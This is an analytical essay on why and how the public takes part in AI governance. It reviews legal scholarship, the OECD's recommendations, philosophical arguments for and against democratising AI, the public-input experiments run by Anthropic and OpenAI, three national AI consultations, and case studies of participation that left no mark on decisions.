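Kaminski and Malgieri offer five reasons why European and American laws have begun to mention the people affected by AI. Each reason can support a different kind of participation, so Kaminski and Malgieri urge lawmakers to decide which one they are acting on.

Democratic participation, the first reason Kaminski and Malgieri discuss, contains all three of Fiorino's rationales. The normative claim is that people should help govern the technologies that affect them because this serves democratic values such as equal representation. Kaminski and Malgieri also cite the legal scholar Michele Estrin Gilman, who makes the substantive claim that participation improves the quality of governance. The instrumental rationale is supported by the research they cite on procedural justice, which finds that people judge an institution's legitimacy more by how fairly it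 acts than by its results. Other scholars they discuss, including Kate Crawford and Mireille Hildebrandt, value participation because it keeps political conflict in the open. They fear that opaque algorithms hide choices that people would otherwise contest. Their view is closer to Stirling's "opening up" than to the aim of a panel that ends in a joint recommendation.

Another reason for public participation is justice for groups that algorithms have harmed or excluded. The argument is partly substantive, since people who have lived with a technology's harms know things about it that its designers don't. The normative part goes further than Fiorino did. Ngozi Okidegbe, a legal scholar, argues that hearings open to everybody are based on the false assumption that people have equal political power, and that oppressed groups therefore need a procedure for stopping a technology's use.

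A third reason for public participation is the shift in privacy law from individuals to groups. Privacy laws have traditionally relied on each person's consent, but someone who sends a DNA sample to a company also exposes information about relatives who never agreed to it. Giving the group a say partly substitutes for the consent its members could not give individually, so the argument is mainly normative.

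The argument from participatory design uses the substantive rationale. The Diverse Voices method, from the University of Washington, asks small groups of people with relevant experience to look for problems in a technology or a draft policy. Its developers want an affordable way to improve the draft, and do not claim that the groups represent the public or will find every problem.

The last reason comes from the theory of regulation. Many AI laws leave companies to identify and reduce their own risks, and companies may understate those risks or do too little about them. Affected groups can monitor both the company and a regulator that is short of staff or too close to the industry. Like public scrutiny in the guidance documents, this role fits none of Fiorino's rationales well, because he was asking how an agency should make its own decisions, whereas under these laws outsiders are meant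 to help police a company's decisions.

Kaminski and Malgieri do not think these theories alone explain the laws. They describe a temporary alliance between campaigners for community control and policymakers who prefer light regulation. Both favour consulting stakeholders, but the campaigners want communities to be able to refuse a technology, while the policymakers want to manage its risks. The resulting laws mostly give the policymakers what they want.

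### What the laws require

American cities provided some of the earliest examples. Oakland set up a Privacy Advisory Commission after residents protested against a mass surveillance plan that included cameras in schools and public housing. At least six of its nine members must live in the city, although its bylaws also favour legal and technical expertise. In Seattle, at least five of the seven members of a working group on police surveillance must represent organisations that serve or protect communities with a history of disproportionate surveillance. Both bodies have only an advisory role.

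In Washington State and Colorado, a state agency that plans to use facial recognition must take public comments, hold at least three community meetings and consider the issues people raise. Colorado also created a task force with a seat for a representative of "disproportionately impacted communities". It took the definition of these communities from state environmental law, which considers factors such as income, housing costs and a history of racism. Environmental policy, Fiorino's field, has thus influenced AI law in Colorado, though not through his article.

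European law covers more organisations but requires less of them. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations planning high-risk processing of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, but the official guidelines suggest that a simple survey can be enough. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. They may, but need not, involve representatives of affected groups. The Act also creates an advisory forum that includes civil society, but its members need "recognised expertise in the field of AI", which would exclude most of the amateurs whom Fiorino wanted to involve.

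Other provisions became weaker during drafting. An early draft of California's rules on risk assessment would have required a business that had not consulted outsiders to explain why. The version proposed in November 2024 says only that an assessment "may involve" them. The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also lost some of its references to stakeholders between draft and final text. As of mid-2025, Kaminski and Malgieri knew of no law that obliged a company or agency to follow stakeholders' recommendations, or that explicitly funded affected groups to develop the skills and knowledge they need. The paper *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* cites a similar complaint that participation lacks "teeth".

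The optional wording makes some sense under the substantive rationale, because if consultation is a way to discover risks, a company that already understands them can reasonably skip it. But if affected people are entitled to a say, they keep that entitlement even when the company is well informed. Kaminski and Malgieri want the law to move towards treating affected people as holders of rights rather than as stakeholders. They see the appeal of calling lived experience a form of expertise, since it puts affected people on a level with technical experts, but they think rights should rank above technical expertise.

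They suggest that regulators could let affected groups veto a system, or order a new risk assessment once enough people have contested its decisions. They concede that strict duties could burden small companies and exhaust the groups that everyone wants to consult. A veto could also go to the best-funded groups rather than the most vulnerable people.

### What the OECD asks of governments

Much of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), concerns AI tools for running consultations. But in one chapter, *What can governments do?*, the OECD also asks governments to involve citizens in governing AI itself. It lists the benefits as greater trust in AI systems, greater legitimacy and a closer match with users' needs. The first two are instrumental, if legitimacy means perceived legitimacy,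 and the third is substantive.

The OECD recommends participation at several stages. It says citizens' assemblies can help set the principles and priorities for AI, because AI policy involves conflicts between values and may affect several generations. This repeats one of Fiorino's normative premises, that technical decisions contain value choices. In late 2024, a citizens' jury in the German state of Baden-Württemberg drew up nine recommendations on involving the public in state-funded AI research, and its members presented them to the science minister in March 2025.

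Citizens can also help design systems. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans help draft a constitution, or set of guiding principles, for an AI system. Citizens can help assess existing systems too, including by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make them fail. At the international level, the OECD suggests learning from the governance of the internet, where governments, companies, technical experts and civil society share in making policy. It admits that this model suffers from unequal power and a lack of binding authority.

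The OECD tells governments not to use AI to predict what citizens think instead of asking them, a warning that is hard to explain by trust and user needs alone. Delgado and colleagues report that some researchers already use language models to generate artificial responses from users. On the substantive rationale, the problem is that the predictions may be wrong, so the objection weakens as they improve. Even a perfect prediction would be inadequate on the normative rationale, because the people concerned would have had no say.

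*The urban right to AI* (2026), a chapter on AI in cities, explicitly makes the normative argument. It proposes a right that gives residents "enforceable standing rather than optional engagement" in decisions about AI in public spaces. The right would apply when a city commissions and buys a system, as well as when it asks for feedback on one already in use. The chapter also makes a substantive argument, because it counts social recognition and inclusion, alongside technical performance, among the things a public-space system should achieve.

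## Do the three rationales hold for AI?

### The relational argument

A right to take part in decisions about AI, like the one *The urban right to AI* proposes for residents, needs a justification that holds even when participation doesn't improve the system. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) offer one in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*. They think most calls to democratise AI rely either on better outcomes, which give no reason for participation where experts do better alone, or on legitimacy, without explaining why legitimacy requires participation. They argue instead from how people ought to treat one another. An official who cuts someone's benefits without listening to them fails to treat them as an equal, even if the decision is correct.

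Wielinga and Buijsman support this partly with research on procedural justice, which Kaminski and Malgieri also cite. People in these studies cared about "voice", the chance to be heard, and "benevolence", the decision maker's evident willingness to consider their needs.

The other support comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who holds that people live under domination when others can determine the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return. Search engines and social media feeds shape what millions of people read. Civil servants in Dutch municipalities have introduced algorithms on their own authority. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that the people affected need some control over such systems to avoid domination. Participants should represent those people, especially members of oppressed groups, and decision makers must give their views due weight.

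The argument from domination is the stronger of the two. Studies of perceived fairness show what makes people feel respected, but a skilful official can produce that feeling without giving anyone influence, so the studies support the instrumental rationale better than the normative one. The argument from domination also does not depend on Fiorino's premise that citizens are the best judges of their own interests, because someone who would have chosen badly can still object to having had no say.

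Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine a similar argument about alignment, which means making AI systems act on chosen values. Reasonable people disagree about values, so a developer cannot justify its choice by proving it correct. Letting the people affected choose is supposed to justify the choice politically instead. They think the most promising version of the argument is that democratic choice prevents illegitimate coercion, which requires four things to be true: alignment can coerce users, the coercion is illegitimate, a democratic procedure can justify it, and a procedure run by ethics experts cannot prevent it. The first condition is doubtful for a chatbot that people can close, but much easier to accept for software that screens benefit claims.

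### Himmelreich's objections

The best-known critic of this programme is the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, and the first of his five objections is that the demand rests on weak grounds. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, set out the reasoning, which has three premises:

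1. Participation costs time and money and may lead to less well-informed decisions, so it needs a justification.
2. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives or involvement in a cooperative system could justify it.
3. AI creates none of these. It coerces only in sectors that were coercive already, such as the courts. Its pervasive effects come from the social structures around it, and it neither creates nor extends cooperative systems.

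Maas and Moreno Inglés reject the third premise. They argue that medicine, finance and the courts now rely on AI so heavily that nobody can opt out, which is coercion in a broader sense. They add that a system's effects cannot be separated from its social setting, because developers build values into the system, for instance when they define what counts as fair. But people can't opt out of electricity or accounting software either, and few would demand a citizens' panel for those.

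Wielinga and Buijsman have a better reply. Social media networks and search engines could not exist without their algorithms, so Himmelreich cannot attribute their effects to an older institution. Public agencies that check benefit claims or predict crime are coercive, so by Himmelreich's own criteria their algorithms need democratic legitimation. An algorithm that changes whom an agency investigates changes how the agency uses its power, so it hardly helps Himmelreich that these agencies were coercive before they bought the software.

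Himmelreich's second objection is that democratising AI is redundant because it overlaps with existing governance. Voters in the European Union, for example, elected the legislators who passed the AI Act. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text would not mean that voters had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that, in principle, a democratic law expressly permitting a practice is enough, unless the legislature neglected the groups affected. But every law leaves choices open, and democracies let employers make many of them. Their reply therefore also needs a reason why the public should control this particular choice.

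The third objection is that participation takes time, money and connections, which the most marginalised people lack, so it can add to the injustice it is meant to correct. Wielinga and Buijsman share the worry that a company may use marginalised people's knowledge mainly for its own benefit. They propose paying participants and involving them more in governing AI than in designing it, because design demands more work and governance gives them more control. They admit that some people, such as benefit recipients who are unable to work, may not be able to take part at all, and officials would have to learn about their needs in other ways. *The urban right to AI* argues that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure and could match spending on AI consultation to the risk.

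Himmelreich also considers broad participation morally short-sighted, because the public would overlook some moral problems and create others. Lastly, he objects that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that prompted calls for it, such as discriminatory hiring software. Wielinga and Buijsman warn against relying on majority votes, but think a process that effectively represents oppressed groups would probably help. They offer no evidence for this and concede that there may be better remedies. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper sympathetic to participatory AI, likewise leaves some decisions to legislation and democratic institutions.

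The two sides are closer than the title of Himmelreich's article suggests. He wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government, which were also Fiorino's subject, more democratic without broadening and deepening participation. Maas and Moreno Inglés, who also do not want everyone involved, favour representative groups with real power, including the power to refuse a system. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions but allow that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

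### Who is entitled to take part?

If affected people are entitled to a say, somebody has to determine who they are. Maas and Moreno Inglés note that a medical system affects a fairly limited group, a government system may affect a whole society, and ChatGPT has users worldwide. Political theorists call the question of who belongs to a democratic public the "boundary problem".

One answer, the all-affected principle, includes everyone whose interests a decision affects. For a widely used AI model, that could mean most of humanity. The narrower all-subjected principle includes only people whom the decision coerces. It would cover citizens who must record their health in a government app or face prosecution, but not people who choose to use a company's chatbot. A third answer limits membership to people with enough shared history or values to listen to one another. A fourth is based on results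 and includes whoever would improve the decision or learn from taking part.

Distinguishing some say from an equal say makes the boundary problem easier, because that problem concerns equal membership, such as the right to vote on the same terms as everyone else. A company can ask outsiders to test a product or advise an oversight board without making them equal members, so it need not first define a world electorate. Employees have a stronger claim than outsiders to equal power inside the company, because they share its culture and have to obey its managers. The wider public can control the company through the democratic state, which matters most when managers and staff agree to put profit before ethics.

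This solution works by reducing what most affected people are entitled to. It also does little for people in a country whose government has no power over the company, since they neither work for the company nor vote for those who regulate it. The problem is milder for a city's benefits software, because the claimants and other residents are fairly easy to identify. The normative rationale is therefore easier to apply to public agencies than to the developers of global AI models.

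### Would public input improve the decisions?

Steingrüber and Baum discuss two versions of the substantive rationale, both of which they call instrumental. One is that people know better than ethics experts what is good for them. Experts may have biases that disadvantage some groups, and members of those groups are unlikely to disadvantage themselves. But defenders of this view have to show that experts are biased and that the public isn't, and explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests.

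The other version relies on the wisdom of crowds, specifically Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. A majority of 101 voters is right about 98 percent of the time if *p* is 0.6, and wrong about 98 percent of the time if *p* is 0.4. Voters who read the same news do not judge independently, and weaker versions of the theorem still require evidence about the particular voters. Experts could also gain accuracy by voting among themselves. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, but many people want the public to choose an AI's values because they doubt that anyone can identify one.

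Lack of expertise is a less serious objection than it looks. *The urban right to AI* proposes that residents decide on a system's objectives, its limits and the acceptable risk, and that experts work within those decisions. But the two tasks overlap. Residents who set a limit on wrongful fraud alerts, for example, need to know how many real frauds the city would then miss.

A child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows that people can supply knowledge a model lacks. According to research cited in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between the rates at which the county accepted Black and white children's cases for investigation. Caseworkers who looked at each family's circumstances as a whole reduced it to 9 percent. But caseworkers are officials, so this is only indirect support for involving the lay public. The smaller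 disparity also doesn't prove that the caseworkers protected more children.

### Two experiments by AI companies

In 2023, about 1,000 Americans helped Anthropic draft a constitution in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. In ordinary constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and train a model to judge and revise its own answers by them. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this technique puts values into a model but leaves open who chooses them. The experiment gave part of that choice to the participants, a sample meant to be broadly representative of American adults.

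The participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Polis identified two groups with different voting patterns, and the organisers kept statements that had broad support in both. They then removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and reworded the results as principles for a public constitution. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

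Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and compared it with a similar model trained on the company's own constitution. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

This is good evidence that developers can train a model on lay people's principles without making it less capable, but weaker evidence that the public makes better decisions. Anthropic staff could have written the same principles and obtained the same model, so the comparison tested only the two lists of principles. Lower bias is an improvement by most standards, but the participants did not choose the test, and no test can show which list contains the right values.

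The method also left out some of the hardest questions. One statement was that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another was nearly the reverse. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the method excluded both. Stirling would have reported that disagreement instead of filtering it out. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, make a similar criticism of a programme in which OpenAI funded ten teams to design procedures for public participation. They found that the programme was based on the assumption that participation should work at a large scale, concern a single model and produce abstract principles that people agree on.

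OpenAI ran its own exercise in 2025, asking more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. They mostly agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI made some changes and declined or postponed others. Unlike the 2023 experiment, this exercise affected a document the company was using. But it was a survey without deliberation, and OpenAI decided which disagreements mattered. The agreement shows that the Model Spec was acceptable to these people, which a company might value for instrumental reasons, but it does not show that OpenAI's changes improved the document.

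Better evidence may be hard to obtain. *Power to the People?* notes that participation that lets both sides learn from each other over time is the hardest kind to measure.

### Three national consultations

For governments, the instrumental rationale is that people will trust AI policy more if they can influence it. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined how three governments consulted the public. The United States asked about AI models with openly available weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Colombia asked about a draft roadmap for ethical AI, and Australia asked about a discussion paper on responsible AI.

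| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 510 (447 published) | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 161 of those published | Individuals, 241 | Academics, 42 |
| Documented effect | Temporary expert group on AI safeguards | None | None specified |

In each country, far less than one percent of the population responded. None of the governments advertised widely. The American notice contained 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia announced the consultation on social media five days before it closed, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. Australia did more, holding a virtual town hall for 345 participants and several roundtables. Its consultation also coincided with an official report on Robodebt, an automated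 scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. That may have made people more eager to comment.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. The American report mentioned the consultation but did not show how it had influenced the text. Australia published a summary of the submissions and set up the expert group after respondents called for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, though a temporary expert group is a modest result for a public consultation.

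They also think such consultations are unlikely to build trust, but they did not measure trust before or after. Their best evidence is an OECD finding that, on average across member countries, only 32 percent of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation. Being consulted gives people little reason to trust a policy more if they expect to be ignored.

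Two experiments that Wielinga and Buijsman discuss come closer to testing the effect. In one, Lee and colleagues used an algorithm to divide goods among a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer. They did think it was fairer when they could discuss and change the division, although 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Perhaps they valued having control, or trying the alternatives convinced them that the algorithm had done well. In the other, Waldman and Martin found that people considered an algorithmic decision illegitimate if it was based on arbitrary or morally dubious grounds, even when the outcome was favourable. So participation may do little to increase trust in a system whose basic purpose people reject. Neither experiment measured whether people trust a real AI policy more after helping to make it.

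### Participation on paper

In October 2026, *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* offered an explanation of how agencies can consult the public extensively without changing much. An agency has to document participation, and it usually chooses the categories in advance, such as the number of meetings or comments on particular features. Suggestions that fit these categories enter the record, but a demand not to use the system at all does not fit, even though it would constrain the agency most. The paper calls this the legibility trap. Its evidence comes from 22 documents about three American cases.

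Allegheny County said that community engagement had been a priority for its child welfare tool and mentioned six meetings about the project. The named external stakeholders included caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups and a judge. None of the documents list families scored by the tool as participants. In separate research, affected families objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger to children, but no official document records this objection as a point to consider. An ethical review mainly examined whether the tool was accurate.

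Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. At a council meeting in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councillor replied that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council renewed the contract. A 2021 ordinance required a hearing and a council vote before the city acquired new surveillance technology, but made an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police could define.

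These cases help to explain participation-washing, a term that suggests deceit. The legibility trap can produce it even when officials hold the meetings sincerely and report them accurately, because the agency still ends up with proof of participation that had no influence. Better record-keeping would not help as long as the record has no place for a refusal.

The evidence is stronger for Allegheny than for Detroit. The main source for the Detroit meeting is a news report, so it cannot show what the official record left out. The council may also have understood Petty and disagreed. A councillor who gives crime victims more weight has not necessarily filtered anyone out. But in Allegheny, the families had no part in the documented process. The two researchers interpreted the documents themselves and reported no statistical measure of how often they agreed. They chose the three cases to illustrate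 different forms of the trap, so the cases do not show how common it is.

Oakland, California, partly avoided this problem. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of the Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. The paper attributes the difference to four conditions: the power to reject a technology was in law before any particular consultation began, the commission was independent of the police, the agency had to justify the technology, and it had to report every year. But the power to reject a technology belongs to the council, which the commission only advises. The commission's nine volunteers also had no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's Office of withholding documents the commission had requested.
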